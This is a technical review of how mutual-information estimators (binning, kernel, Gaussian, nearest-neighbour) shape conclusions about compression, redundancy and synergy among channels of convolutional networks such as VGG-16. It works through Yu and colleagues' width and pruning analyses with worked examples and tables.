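All the rows use the same activations, and none contains a calculation error. Which row best describes the network depends on how small a difference in activation the later layers can use, and the binning does not show that.

Binning whole grids quickly brings the estimate back to log N. A channel in the last block of VGG-16 has 196 values per image, so even two bins per value allow 2¹⁹⁶ patterns, and nearly every image has its own pattern. Geiger reports that Goldfeld and colleagues found estimates close to log N in every layer of a convolutional network, even with only two bins per unit.

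Adding noise has the same effect as binning. Safaai and colleagues score how much of its input a channel captures with the formula ½ ln(1 + s/σ₀²), where s is the variance of the channel's signal and σ₀² is the variance of a hypothetical noise. They set σ₀² to the median s of the layer, so the median channel scores ½ ln 2, about 0.35 nats, in every layer of every network. They call the scores proxies and use them mainly to rank channels within a layer.

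### How estimators changed the conclusions about compression

The best-known dispute over such choices concerned whole layers. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby studied a small network with 4,096 possible inputs and tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1. They divided that range into 30 bins and estimated each layer's information about the input and about the label throughout training. Both estimates rose at first, but then the information about the input declined for a long time. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby linked this decline, which they called compression, to the network's ability to handle new data.

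Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the decline with tanh units but found none in the layers with rectifiers. They explained the difference with a single unit that multiplies a random input by a weight. As the weight grows, the binned information of a tanh unit first rises and then falls to about 1 bit, because nearly all its outputs end up in the two outermost bins. A rectifier has no upper limit, so its information keeps rising. They attributed the compression to tanh units reaching their limits, as measured with those particular bins. They also described linear networks that compute the same function but give different estimates of information about the input, which makes comparisons between architectures doubtful.

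Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the original measurement with smaller bins, and the curves rose towards ln 4,096, about 8.3 nats, the constant that theory predicts. The earlier estimates had dropped because activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together and so landed in the same bins, while the exact information never fell. Goldfeld and colleagues also trained networks with real noise added to every hidden unit, which makes the mutual information finite and a property of the network itself. A little noise did no harm, and a network for handwritten digits made about 50 validation errors with or without it. For one experiment, their theorem required 4 billion samples to guarantee an estimation error below 0.8 nats, but they used 4 million after checking that more didn't change the result.

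Geiger reviewed 20 works on the question and found compression less common than first claimed. He concluded that results from different estimators are not comparable, since the estimators measure different things under the same name. Even two binning methods can give different results for the same network. *A Geometric Perspective on Information Plane Analysis* (Basirat, Geiger and Roth, 2021) compared bins of fixed width with adaptive bins, each one-tenth as wide as the unit's current range. In one network, a penalty on large weights shrank the activations of a two-unit layer from an area of about 47 by 69 to about 7 by 7. This shrinkage appeared as compression in the fixed-bin estimates. The adaptive-bin estimates were unaffected by the change of scale and mainly reflected that the classes had become easier to separate.

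*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) keeps this geometric reading, in which binned estimates can track clustering rather than a real loss of information. Another response is to study networks whose exact information is finite. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, analysed networks with quantized activations, which can take only a limited set of values. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, went further and used units that are either on or off. They trained 375 networks and found that compression was frequent but had no consistent link with accuracy. The rank correlation between a layer's information about the input and the network's accuracy ranged from −0.76 to +0.86, depending on the task and architecture.

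Even when the information is finite, it can be impossible to estimate. Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that 10,000 images are enough for a layer of about ten binary units. Eight units with 8-bit activations have about 10¹⁹ joint states, and a reliable estimate would take around 10³⁵ samples. With too few samples, estimates climb towards log N, where N is the number of samples, regardless of what the network computes.

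### Averages, correlations and nearest neighbours

Studies of individual channels usually avoid this problem by reducing each grid to its average, a step called global average pooling. Issitt, Merino and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Neural Learning Dynamics Through Latent Mutual Information*, do this for VGG-16 and two ResNets, another family of image networks. They sort the averages into 20 bins, count how often each bin occurs with each class, and compute mutual information from the frequencies. Using one number per channel makes the counting manageable. But if a channel responds on the left for cats and equally strongly on the right for dogs, its average is the same for both, so its estimated information about the label is zero.

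Safaai and colleagues use correlations instead. Their target is the network's output margin T, which is a number and not a category. If T and the averaged channels follow a joint Gaussian distribution, then

I(T; C₁) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

I(T; C₁, C₂) = −½ ln(1 − R²)

where ρ is the correlation between the margin and the channel, and R² is the share of the margin's variance that a linear combination of the two channels explains. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.14 nats. The formulas are fast and need no bins, but they only detect linear relationships. For an exclusive-or pair, no linear combination predicts the target, so R² is zero and the formula gives no information for the pair and no synergy.

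The Gaussian formulas do detect another kind of synergy. Suppose one channel carries the margin plus an unrelated signal, and a second carries only the unrelated signal. The second is uncorrelated with the margin, but subtracting it from the first recovers the margin exactly. A Gaussian estimate of synergy therefore mostly measures this cancellation.

A third method, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published in 2004 and which is known as KSG, uses distances between nearest neighbours. Each image is a point whose coordinates are the channel's value and the target's value. For each point, the method finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, taking the larger of the two coordinate differences as the distance. It then counts how many other points lie closer than that in the channel's value alone (n_C) and in the target's value alone (n_T). The estimate is

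I(T; C) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_C + 1) + ψ(n_T + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large numbers. If the two variables are related, points that are close in one tend to be close in the other, so the counts are small and the estimate is high. KSG can detect curved relationships that a correlation misses. But it too has a setting, k, and it doesn't escape the problem of determinism. If the channel and the target are identical, the estimate is ψ(N) − ψ(k), which for 5,000 images and k = 3 is 7.59 nats and keeps growing as images are added. It also assumes continuous values, whereas a channel with a rectifier may be exactly zero for many images.

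### Does a fixed estimator solve the problem?

Issitt and colleagues acknowledge that estimators often disagree in scale and sometimes in trend. They therefore use the same estimator, bins and preprocessing throughout, and interpret only relative differences within a model. This is reasonable within limits, because an error that is the same for every channel can't change their order. Removing the channels they rank highest also reduces accuracy more than removing random ones, so their ranking captures something the network uses.

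The error can differ between channels, though. Suppose ten equal bins span each channel's own range. A channel whose averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1 has an entropy of 2.30 nats. If one image in 10,000 produces a value of 10, the bins become ten times as wide, all the other images fall into the first bin, and the entropy drops to 0.001 nats. A neighbouring channel without such an outlier would seem far more informative, even though the two respond identically to 9,999 of every 10,000 images.

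With a fixed bin width, noise level or kernel width, the estimate depends on the scale of each channel. Many networks follow each convolution with batch normalization, which brings every channel to a standard spread, so rescaling a channel before this step has almost no effect on the output. When Safaai and colleagues rescaled channels in this way, the networks' predictions stayed the same for 99.9% of images, but the ranking of channels by variance before normalization had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the original ranking. After normalization, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. A comparison within one model can therefore depend on whether the researcher reads the activations before or after normalization.

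The most direct way to test whether two estimators agree is to rank the same channels with both. Safaai and colleagues did this for the information that each channel carries about the output margin, in networks trained on CIFAR-100. The mean correlation between the Gaussian and KSG rankings was 0.099 in ResNet-18, 0.015 in VGG-16 and 0.103 in MobileNetV2, so a channel's rank under one method barely predicts its rank under the other.

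One possible reason is that the Gaussian formula misses nonlinear relationships. Another is that most channels carry so little information about the margin that sampling noise determines their order under KSG. A correlation of 0.1, for example, corresponds to only 0.005 nats. The published correlations don't show which explanation is right. Safaai and colleagues found that some broader relationships between their measures survived a change of method, but they don't claim that the estimators agree channel by channel. Anyone who claims that a particular channel is among the most informative in its layer therefore needs to name the estimator and provide other evidence, such as the effect of removing the channel.

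### Synergy from too few images

Even a fixed estimator treats single channels and pairs differently. With a limited sample, an entropy computed from observed frequencies tends to be too low, because rare states are missing or the counts are uneven by chance. For a variable with K possible states and N samples, the shortfall is roughly (K − 1)/2N nats. Mutual information adds two single entropies and subtracts a joint one. If A has a states and B has b states, the joint variable has ab, so the errors combine to

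(ab − 1)/2N − (a − 1)/2N − (b − 1)/2N = (a − 1)(b − 1)/2N

This is positive, so the estimate is too high on average, even for variables that are completely unrelated. For a pair of channels with ten bins each, A has 100 states instead of 10, which makes the bias 11 times as large as for one channel. The table gives the approximate bias in nats for channels that carry no information about the label and are independent of one another:

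| Bins per channel | Classes | Images | One channel | Pair | Apparent trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.24 | −0.16 |
| 10 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.09 | 0.98 | −0.80 |
| 20 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.19 | 3.95 | −3.57 |
| 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

With ten bins, 100 classes and 5,000 images, two channels that carry no information about the label seem to have 0.80 nats of net synergy about it. With ten classes and 10,000 images, the same kind of pair seems to have almost none. Someone comparing the two data sets could mistake this difference for a property of the networks.

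The formula is a first-order approximation that works best with many images for every combination of states. The second row has 10,000 combinations and only 5,000 images. If all combinations are equally likely, a direct calculation of the expected estimate gives 0.99 nats for the pair, so the approximation happens to be good. With 20 bins, the direct calculation gives about 2.1 nats, little more than half the formula's value. Real channels rarely fill their bins evenly, which usually makes the bias smaller.

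The bias also depends on how similar the two channels are. A channel and its exact copy can occupy only ten of the 100 joint bins, so in the second row the pair's bias is 0.09, the same as for one channel, and the apparent trade-off is +0.09. For two independent channels, the apparent trade-off is −0.80. The copies therefore look slightly redundant and the independent channels look strongly synergistic, although neither pair carries any information about the label. A study that doesn't correct for this bias could find more synergy between dissimilar channels even if no channel in the layer had learned anything.

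*Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* finds the same imbalance when it separates redundancy from synergy. With R bins per source, S values of the target and N samples, the bias of synergy grows as S × R²/N, while the bias of redundancy grows only as S × R/N. In simulations where redundancy was truly larger, uncorrected estimates from few samples made synergy look larger. Because the bias shrinks smoothly as the sample grows, one of the proposed corrections extrapolates from estimates at different sample sizes to the value for unlimited data.

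A simpler check is shuffling, which Skean and colleagues apply to kernel estimates. If a researcher shuffles the labels among the images, any remaining information is due to chance. Gaussian estimates do well on this check. With 5,000 images, the expected bias is about 0.0001 nats for one channel and 0.0002 for a pair, so the biases cancel out in the trade-off. When Safaai and colleagues shuffled the labels, their estimates of task information fell by a factor of 50. The Gaussian formulas avoid most of the false synergy that bins create, but they miss exclusive-or altogether.

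## Three layer-level quantities and their results in small networks

Yu and colleagues used the kernel estimator to describe a whole convolutional layer with three numbers. They used these numbers to explain why adding filters improves accuracy only up to a point. The work first appeared in 2018, with experiments on two datasets of small images, and its last revision, in 2020, added two more datasets. The target is the input image, except in one experiment that also uses the class label.

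### From four unknown parts to three measurable numbers

The first quantity is the joint information that all the channels of a layer carry about the image X. For a layer with m channels it is

I(X; C₁, …, Cₘ)

This measures how much of the image the layer preserves as a whole, however the channels divide it up.

The other two quantities describe pairs of channels. The three measurable informations cannot fix a pair's redundancy R, unique parts U₁ and U₂ and synergy S separately, so Yu and colleagues chose two combinations that they do fix. One is the redundancy-synergy trade-off, R − S. The other starts from twice the joint information and subtracts both single informations:

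2 I(X; C₁, C₂) − I(X; C₁) − I(X; C₂) = U₁ + U₂ + 2S

Twice the joint information is 2R + 2U₁ + 2U₂ + 2S. Subtracting the two single informations, which sum to 2R + U₁ + U₂, leaves U₁ + U₂ + 2S. Yu and colleagues call this the "weighted non-redundant information", since it contains no redundancy but counts synergy twice. They express both pairwise quantities as percentages of the pair's joint information and average the percentages over all m(m − 1)/2 pairs in the layer.

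The two pairwise quantities add up to R + U₁ + U₂ + S, the pair's joint information, so the two percentages always add up to 100. When the trade-off falls from 60% to 40%, the weighted non-redundant information must rise from 40% to 60%. The second curve is therefore not independent evidence for the first.

With the image as target, there is a simpler way to read both numbers. For channels with finitely many values, the exact trade-off is just the mutual information between the two channels, and the weighted non-redundant information becomes

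H(C₁ | C₂) + H(C₂ | C₁)

which is the uncertainty about each channel that remains once the other is known. Information theorists call this sum the variation of information and use it as a distance between two variables. So if the estimates were exact, one quantity would measure how much two channels overlap and the other how far apart they are. Neither would isolate synergy.

### One bit of redundancy can hide one bit of synergy

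Let a, b and c be independent fair bits, and let the target be the pair (a, b xor c), where xor is exclusive-or. The first channel carries (a, b) and the second carries (a, c). Both channels carry a. Neither channel alone gives any information about b xor c, but together they determine it. The natural reading is one bit of redundancy, one bit of synergy and no unique information.

Each channel alone has 1 bit of information about the target and the pair has 2, so the trade-off is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The weighted non-redundant information is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 bits, or 100% of the joint information, although half of that information is available from either channel. Here are the same quantities, in bits, for this pair and for three simpler ones:

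| Target | First channel | Second channel | Joint information | Trade-off | Weighted non-redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (a, b) | a | b | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| b xor c | b | c | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| (a, b xor c) | (a, b) | (a, c) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The second and fourth rows have the same values for all three quantities, but losing a channel has different effects. In the second row, it removes information that only that channel carried, while in the fourth it leaves the information about a intact and removes all the information the pair carried about b xor c. In the third row, the weighted non-redundant information is 2 bits, even though the two channels jointly carry only 1, because synergy is counted twice.

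This kind of cancellation also matters for real images. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) splits CIFAR-10 photographs into bands, such as ranges of spatial frequency, and decomposes the information the bands carry about the class. Redundant and synergistic information are both large, and unique information is small. A reader who saw only the difference between redundancy and synergy could conclude that the bands hardly interact. The bands are parts of the input and not channels of a network, but channel studies often use the class label as a target too.

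Whether redundancy and synergy can cancel in an exact measurement depends on the target. If the target in the fourth row were the full triple (a, b, c), which determines both channels as an image does, each channel would carry 2 bits and the pair 3. The trade-off would be 1 bit, which is the bit the channels share. An exact trade-off of zero means that the channels are independent when the target is the whole image, but when the target is the label, it may result from a good deal of redundancy and synergy that cancel.

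### The networks and what the estimates showed

The smaller networks resembled LeNet-5, an early convolutional network for handwritten digits. They had two convolutional layers with five-by-five filters, two pooling layers and two fully connected layers. Yu and colleagues trained them on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. For HASYv2, a set of handwritten symbols, and Fruits 360, a set of fruit photographs, they used AlexNet, a larger image network, reduced to three convolutional layers.

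In the 2018 version, Yu and colleagues trained LeNet networks for ten epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 128 images, and computed their estimates from batches of the same size. The networks used either rectifiers or sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at both ends. To study width, they varied the number of filters in some layers and fixed the rest. On MNIST, for instance, they varied the number in the first layer while keeping 12 in the second, then varied the number in the second while keeping 6 in the first. They averaged test accuracies over ten training runs.

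Yu and colleagues first checked their estimates against the data processing inequality, a theorem by which a later layer can't contain more information about the image than an earlier layer that supplies all its input. The estimates satisfied this inequality from image to output. They also satisfied the corresponding inequality for the error signals that travel backwards during training, with a kernel constant of 0.1 instead of 5. Yu and colleagues recommend this check before drawing conclusions from information curves. It can expose a bad estimator, but it is easy to pass when several layers have reached the same maximum, since equal values satisfy the inequality.

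The joint information reached its maximum in narrow layers. On Fruits 360, 6 filters in the first convolutional layer, 12 in the second and 16 in the third were enough to bring all three layers to 4.7281 bits, the average estimated entropy of the input batches, which no layer can exceed. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the joint information also reached its maximum with only a few filters. Adding more filters after that raised test accuracy at first, but further widening didn't reliably help and sometimes made it worse.

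The pairwise trade-off became a smaller share of each pair's joint information as the number of filters grew, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Fruits 360. It stayed positive in every network tested.

### The argument about width

Yu and colleagues use the pairwise results to explain the accuracies. Two layers of different width may both contain all the measurable information about the image, so the joint information can't explain why their accuracies differ. But the wider layer has a lower trade-off. They interpret this as a shift from redundancy towards synergy within pairs, which gives the rest of the network more varied input, and suggest that it is perhaps one of the main reasons extra filters help.

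Widening stops helping, they explain, because the joint information has a ceiling and the non-redundant information is always less than the joint information, however many filters a layer has. They connect this ceiling to accuracy through theorems that relate the smallest possible classification error to mutual information. They recommend using enough filters to preserve the input and reach a good trade-off, but not expecting more filters to help indefinitely. They acknowledge that their results give no concrete rule for the number of filters, and they experimented with a separate stopping test based on information about the label.

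The explanation fits the curves and includes only modest claims about what an engineer can decide from them. But it holds only if the joint-information ceiling describes the layer, the falling trade-off describes interaction between channels, and both are relevant to classification.

### How much of the ceiling comes from the estimator

Multiplying kernel matrices makes images look less and less alike, even when every channel is a copy of the first. The size of this effect at Yu and colleagues' batch size is easy to work out in an idealised case. Take 128 images and let every two of them be equally similar at the input. A similarity of 0.46 gives the batch an entropy of 4.73 bits, the same as on Fruits 360. Let each channel likewise assign one similarity to every pair of images. With α tending to 1, the estimated informations about the image, in bits, are as follows:

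| Similarity in each channel | One channel | Two channels | Trade-off as share of the pair's information | Weighted non-redundant | Six channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.45 | 18% | 1.18 | 2.93 |
| 0.7 | 2.08 | 3.12 | 34% | 2.07 | 4.50 |
| 0.5 | 3.07 | 4.08 | 51% | 2.01 | 4.72 |
| 0.3 | 3.90 | 4.57 | 71% | 1.34 | 4.73 |

These values don't depend on how the channels are related, so they hold even for exact copies. Six copies of a channel with similarity 0.5 come within about 0.01 bits of the ceiling, although one copy has only 3.07 bits and the other five add nothing. The first layer also reached its ceiling on Fruits 360 with six filters. This match may be a coincidence, since real images are not all equally similar, but the example of the copies shows that reaching the ceiling with six filters is not evidence that the filters complement one another.

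The trade-off column has the same defect. All the information in a pair of exact copies is redundant, so the true share is 100% in every row. The estimates range from 18% to 71%, although only the distance between activations relative to the kernel width changes between rows. Dividing a channel's activations by about 2.6 raises its similarities from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers the estimated trade-off from 51% to 18%. Someone who saw that drop while widening a layer could mistake it for a shift towards synergy.

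*Information flows of diverse autoencoders* (2021) also reports that large-scale features inflate the kernel estimate of entropy. If wider networks learn channels with smaller activations, a fixed kernel width would by itself produce the trend that Yu and colleagues observed. Measuring untrained networks of the same widths would be a good test. If their layers reach 4.7281 bits with the same number of filters, the ceiling does not depend on learning. Rescaling the trained channels to a common spread would show how much of the fall in the trade-off remains.

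A different estimator has a similar ceiling when the target is the label. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) records which units are on or off for each image and computes how much this pattern reveals about the class. This method needs no bins or kernels because the rectifiers already divide activations into on and off. But once nearly every image has a unique pattern, the estimate approaches the entropy of the labels even if the network has learned nothing about the classes, and standard bias corrections do not fix this. The paper therefore reports the number of distinct patterns divided by the number of images beside each estimate, so readers can see when the estimate is meaningless. Estimates of the joint information in a convolutional layer need a similar warning.

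### What a falling pairwise average can mean

When a pair of channels reaches the ceiling, its joint information is simply the input entropy H. If all pairs do, the average trade-off as a share of joint information is

(2 × average single-channel information / H) − 1

On Fruits 360, the average trade-off would be 69% if each channel carried 4 bits and 27% if each carried 3. The whole drop would come from each channel being less informative on its own, because the formula doesn't include how channels combine. Pairs below the ceiling don't follow the formula exactly, but the closer they are to the ceiling, the less their trade-off reflects interaction.

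Even with perfect estimates, averaging over pairs can make a layer seem less redundant as it widens when the share of removable channels hasn't changed. If every channel has exactly one duplicate and is independent of all the others, half the channels can be removed without loss at any width. With 4 channels, 2 of the 6 pairs are duplicates with a trade-off of 100% and the other pairs have zero, so the average is 33%. With 8 channels the average is 14%, and with 16 it is 7%.

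Yu and colleagues' description of the trend, "synergy gradually dominates", also conflicts with their finding that the trade-off stays positive, which means that redundancy still exceeds synergy. The trade-off can fall without any synergy. If a pair of channels has 1 bit of redundancy and nothing else, the trade-off is 100% of its joint information. If each channel then gains 1 bit of unique information, the joint information rises to 3 bits and the trade-off falls to 33%, while synergy stays at zero. Channels that specialise in different patterns would produce this result.

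Yu and colleagues remark that the positive values may suggest that redundancy is always larger than synergy. With the image as target, this is closer to a mathematical result than an empirical finding, because the exact trade-off can't be negative. The kernel estimate isn't guaranteed to be nonnegative, so the positive values are some evidence that the estimate is reasonable, but not that trained channels tend toward redundancy.

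### Information about the image and accuracy on the class

The link to accuracy has a further weakness, because the theorems concern information about the class. Under Hellman and Raviv's 1970 bound, for instance, the best possible classifier's error rate is at most half the uncertainty about the class, in bits, that remains once the features are known. If 0.1 bits remain, that classifier errs at most 5% of the time. Information about the image can't be substituted in the bound, since a layer may keep the background of every photograph and lose the animal.

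This upper bound on error also cannot explain a plateau, because it only guarantees a minimum accuracy. Explaining a plateau requires a lower bound on error, such as the one Fano's inequality provides. And if a layer contained all the information about the image, it would contain all the information the image offers about the class, so the later layers could in principle classify as well as any classifier with access to the original pixels. The joint-information ceiling would then not limit accuracy any more than the data already limit it for every classifier.

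The claim that non-redundant information stays below the joint information adds little to this. It is true by definition if non-redundant information means U₁ + U₂ + S. For the weighted version that Yu and colleagues measured, it holds only when redundancy exceeds synergy, which is the same as saying that the trade-off is positive. It fails in the exclusive-or row of the earlier table, where the weighted version is 2 bits and the joint information is 1 bit.

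Width, redundancy and accuracy may still be connected. Testing this would require computing the same pairwise quantities with the label as target, correcting for activation scale, and comparing networks that vary in both width and accuracy. The result would still be only a correlation, because wider layers also have more parameters and train differently, and either difference could both raise accuracy and lower the trade-off.

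### Compression in the modified information plane

The information plane is a graph that plots a layer's information about the image against its information about the label over the course of training. The dispute over compression concerned curves on this graph. For the convolutional networks, Yu and colleagues found that both quantities rose quickly and then levelled off, without compression.

Yu and colleagues then drew a second plane in which the average weighted non-redundant information replaces the layer's joint information on both axes. In this plane the curves do turn back. The effect appeared on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, HASYv2 and Fruits 360 and was stronger with sigmoid units than with rectifiers. They conclude that the choice of estimator explains most of the earlier disagreement, and that removing redundancy makes the compression visible.

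The ordinary plane shows a decline only when the layer's estimated information falls. The modified plane, however, uses the weighted non-redundant information, 2 I(X; C₁, C₂) − I(X; C₁) − I(X; C₂), which can fall even when all three mutual information terms rise. Suppose that early in training each channel of a pair has 3 bits of information about the image and the pair together has 4.5. The weighted non-redundant information is 9 − 6 = 3 bits. Later, each channel has 4 bits and the pair has 4.7, so the result is 9.4 − 8 = 1.4 bits. The modified plane would show compression by more than half, although each channel and the pair carry more information about the image.

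The idealised batch of 128 images produces a curve that rises and then falls without any learning. As activations grow and the similarity within each channel drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the weighted non-redundant information rises from 1.18 to 2.07 bits, stays near 2 and then falls to 1.34. The estimates for one channel and for two channels rise at every step. Activations tend to grow early in training, so a fixed kernel width might produce a rise followed by a fall anyway.

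If the estimates were exact, a fall on the image axis would mean that the two channels in an average pair were becoming more alike, which could help explain why trained layers tolerate pruning. But this differs from a layer discarding details of its input, and calling both "compression" makes the old dispute harder to resolve.

### Width in later studies

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, extend the trade-off beyond pairs with a measure called the degree of redundancy. It is the number of single sources that can each provide a typical bit of information about the target. They prove that it equals the sum of the information each source provides alone, divided by the information all the sources provide together, so computing it doesn't require choosing a definition of redundancy. For two channels, it equals Yu and colleagues' trade-off plus one, so a trade-off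 of 40% corresponds to a degree of 1.4.

Gutknecht and colleagues varied the width of the narrow layer in a convolutional autoencoder, a network that compresses an image through that layer and then reconstructs it. They trained on photographs of faces and used the input image as the target. They randomly rounded activations to a limited set of levels, which makes the mutual information well defined. Among layers of 12 to 20 units, the wider ones had a higher degree of redundancy after training. This looks like the opposite of a trade-off that falls with width.

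Both trends can occur in the same network. Suppose every pair of channels in a layer has already reached a ceiling of 4.73 bits. Six channels with 3.5 bits each then have an average pairwise trade-off of 48%, and the layer as a whole has a degree of redundancy of 4.4. With twelve channels of 3 bits each, the pairwise trade-off drops to 27%, but the degree of redundancy rises to 7.6. Any two channels overlap less in the wider layer, yet a typical bit is available from more channels. The degree of redundancy is more relevant to how many channels the layer could lose, and the pairwise average can be misleading.

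*Evaluating the Efficiency of Latent Spaces via the Coupling-Matrix* (2025) studied much wider layers in fully connected networks. It trained two-layer networks on CIFAR-100 for 500 epochs each, with every combination of 768, 1,536, 3,072, 4,608 and 6,144 units per layer, and tracked a redundancy score for each layer, computed without a target. Accuracy improved with width, but the gains diminished beyond 4,608 units. Very wide layers became strongly redundant, the first layer most of all. The accuracies are consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that width has diminishing returns, but the explanation is nearly the reverse of theirs, since here redundancy grew as the gains from extra units shrank.

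Bonet, Ortega and colleagues (2021), in *Channel redundancy and overlap in convolutional neural networks with channel-wise NNK graphs*, measured the overlap between channels based on which images are neighbours in each channel. The overlap was considerable and varied with depth and with the strength of regularisation, the constraints that discourage a network from memorising its training data. In the last convolutional layer, it correlated with performance on new data. This supports the idea that relations among channels are related to generalisation, although the measure doesn't involve synergy.

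Safaai and colleagues sorted the channels of each layer into types by their individual scores, and compared pairs within a type with pairs across types. In the early layers, correlation-based redundancy was 1.14 to 1.25 times as high within types as across them. The difference in synergy between the two kinds of pair was centred near zero, so synergy may have been present but didn't follow the grouping. If synergy distinguished well-organised layers, one might have expected it to follow the grouping to some extent. Their Gaussian measure would miss exclusive-or relationships, and they didn't vary the width, so the result is only indirect evidence about the 2018 argument.

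These studies differ from Yu and colleagues' experiments in their targets, estimators or networks, so none of them is a replication. The closest follow-up, *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Renyi's Entropy* (2019), is by the same researchers but uses tensor kernels. All four researchers from the 2018 work later contributed to Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues' *Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Tensor Kernels and Matrix-Based Entropy*, which also uses tensor kernels. This approach represents the whole layer with a single matrix, so it lacks the separate channel matrices used to calculate the two pairwise quantities.

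## Measurements inside VGG-16

The falling redundancy-synergy trade-off and the other pairwise results came from small networks. For VGG-16, Yu and colleagues reported the information in whole layers, a count of necessary channels and a score for single channels, but not the trade-off. An early version of the work used only networks like LeNet-5, and the last version still lists VGG and ResNet among the networks they hope to examine. Citing the work as evidence of synergy between VGG-16's channels is therefore an extrapolation. The method did not rule out measuring the trade-off in VGG-16, since pairwise estimates avoid the worst of the saturation that affects whole layers.

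### Whole layers at the ceiling

Yu and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and estimated how much information each of its 16 layers carried about the image. The estimates satisfied the data processing inequality, and in the later layers they rose quickly during training. The estimates for the early layers saturated, which tends to happen with products of many kernel matrices, so only the later layers tested the inequality.

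Jónsson, Cherubini and Eleftheriou (2020), in *Convergence Behavior of DNNs with Mutual-Information-Based Regularization*, applied the same estimator to VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and their estimates violated the inequality. A different kernel width could explain this, since the width determines which layers reach the ceiling. Binning did no better, producing estimates of almost no information about the label in the last convolutional layers, although the network classified more than 90% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

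### A test that kept 21 of 512 channels

Yu and colleagues also asked how many channels a layer needs. They studied Conv5-3, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, with the class label Y as the target. On CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel images, each of this layer's 512 channels is normally only a two-by-two grid.

Suppose S is the set of channels selected so far and R is the rest. The selection is complete when the rest add nothing about the label:

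I(R; Y | S) = 0

This is conditional mutual information, the information that R supplies to someone who already knows S. Estimates from real data never reach exactly zero, so the method uses a permutation test to decide when to stop:

1. Move a candidate channel t from R to S, and estimate how much the remaining channels still add about the label.
2. Shuffle t's grids among the images, leaving the labels in place, and estimate the same quantity again. Repeat this many times.
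3. If the real candidate leaves less to add than almost all the shuffled ones, keep it and try another. Otherwise discard it and stop.

The test kept 21 channels in Conv5-3. In the second convolutional layer of a LeNet-5 network trained on MNIST, it kept 5 of 128. Yu and colleagues think both numbers are probably too low and consider the method unfinished.

Synergy is one reason to expect underestimates. Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of two channels and neither has been selected. If the first is the candidate, the second still adds 1 bit of information about the label, because the two together determine it, but if the first is shuffled, the second adds nothing. Because the second channel adds more with the real candidate than with the shuffled one, the test discards the first channel and stops, even though the label can't be recovered without that channel.

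The test may also have stopped at 21 channels because of saturation. Conditional mutual information is the uncertainty about the label given S, minus the uncertainty given S and R together. The second term involves all 512 channels. Once their product separates every image, that term is zero whatever the channels contain, and the estimate depends only on S. But S can saturate too. If each channel gave every pair of images a similarity of 0.8, the product for 21 channels would be 0.8²¹, or about 0.009. In a batch of 128 images, the estimated uncertainty about the label would then be less than 0.01 bits, even if the 21 channels had nothing to do with the label. A shuffled candidate would lower the similarities as much as a real one, so the test would stop. The number 21 may therefore depend as much on the kernel width as on VGG-16, which repeating the test at several widths would settle.

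### An information-bottleneck score for single channels

For pruning, Yu and colleagues suggest a different calculation, based on the information bottleneck, the idea that a good representation keeps what matters for the label and discards the rest of the input. Each channel receives the score

I(X; C) − β I(C; Y)

where X is the image and β sets how much the label counts. They set β to 2. A low score means an important channel, one that carries little about the image beyond what predicts the class. In Conv5-3, nearly 55% of the channels scored above a chosen threshold and so counted as less important.

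That leaves about 230 channels, compared with the 21 that the permutation test kept in the same layer. The test checks whether a channel adds anything to those already selected, while the score is computed for each channel alone. Two copies of a binary label would each score 1 − 2 = −1, so selecting by score would keep both, although one would be enough.

The score also undervalues synergistic channels. One channel of an exclusive-or pair alone carries 1 bit about the image and nothing about the label, so it scores 1. A dead channel, which is zero for every image, scores 0 and so ranks as more important. When β is 2, any channel ranks below a dead one if less than half of its information is about the label.

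Yu and colleagues support the 55% figure by noting that the scores are distributed much like an older measure, the average percentage of zeros in a channel. They also cite earlier pruning work to argue that a network can lose more than half its filters with a negligible drop in accuracy. This evidence makes the figure plausible as a rough pruning fraction, but it doesn't show that these particular channels are expendable.

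### One kernel for the whole layer

Wickstrøm and colleagues' tensor kernel applies one Gaussian kernel, K, to a layer's complete output, which avoids multiplying hundreds of matrices. K equals the product of the channel kernels if they all have the same width σ as K, but σ can be chosen to suit the whole layer.

To align K with the labels, they build a second matrix L, with entries of 1 for two images of the same class and practically 0 otherwise, and look for the σ that maximises

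Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²)

This quotient is 1 when the layer's similarities match the labels perfectly. The batches held 100 images, so no estimate could exceed log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. They fixed σ at 8 for the input images after finding consistent results for values between 4 and 12.

The curves average two training runs of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. On training images, several layers first gained information about both the image and the label, then lost information about the image. On test images, the gain was just as clear, but only the output layer showed the later loss. The network correctly classified nearly all the training images and about 90% of the test images. The estimates satisfied the data processing inequality for every layer but one, although the differences between early layers were small.

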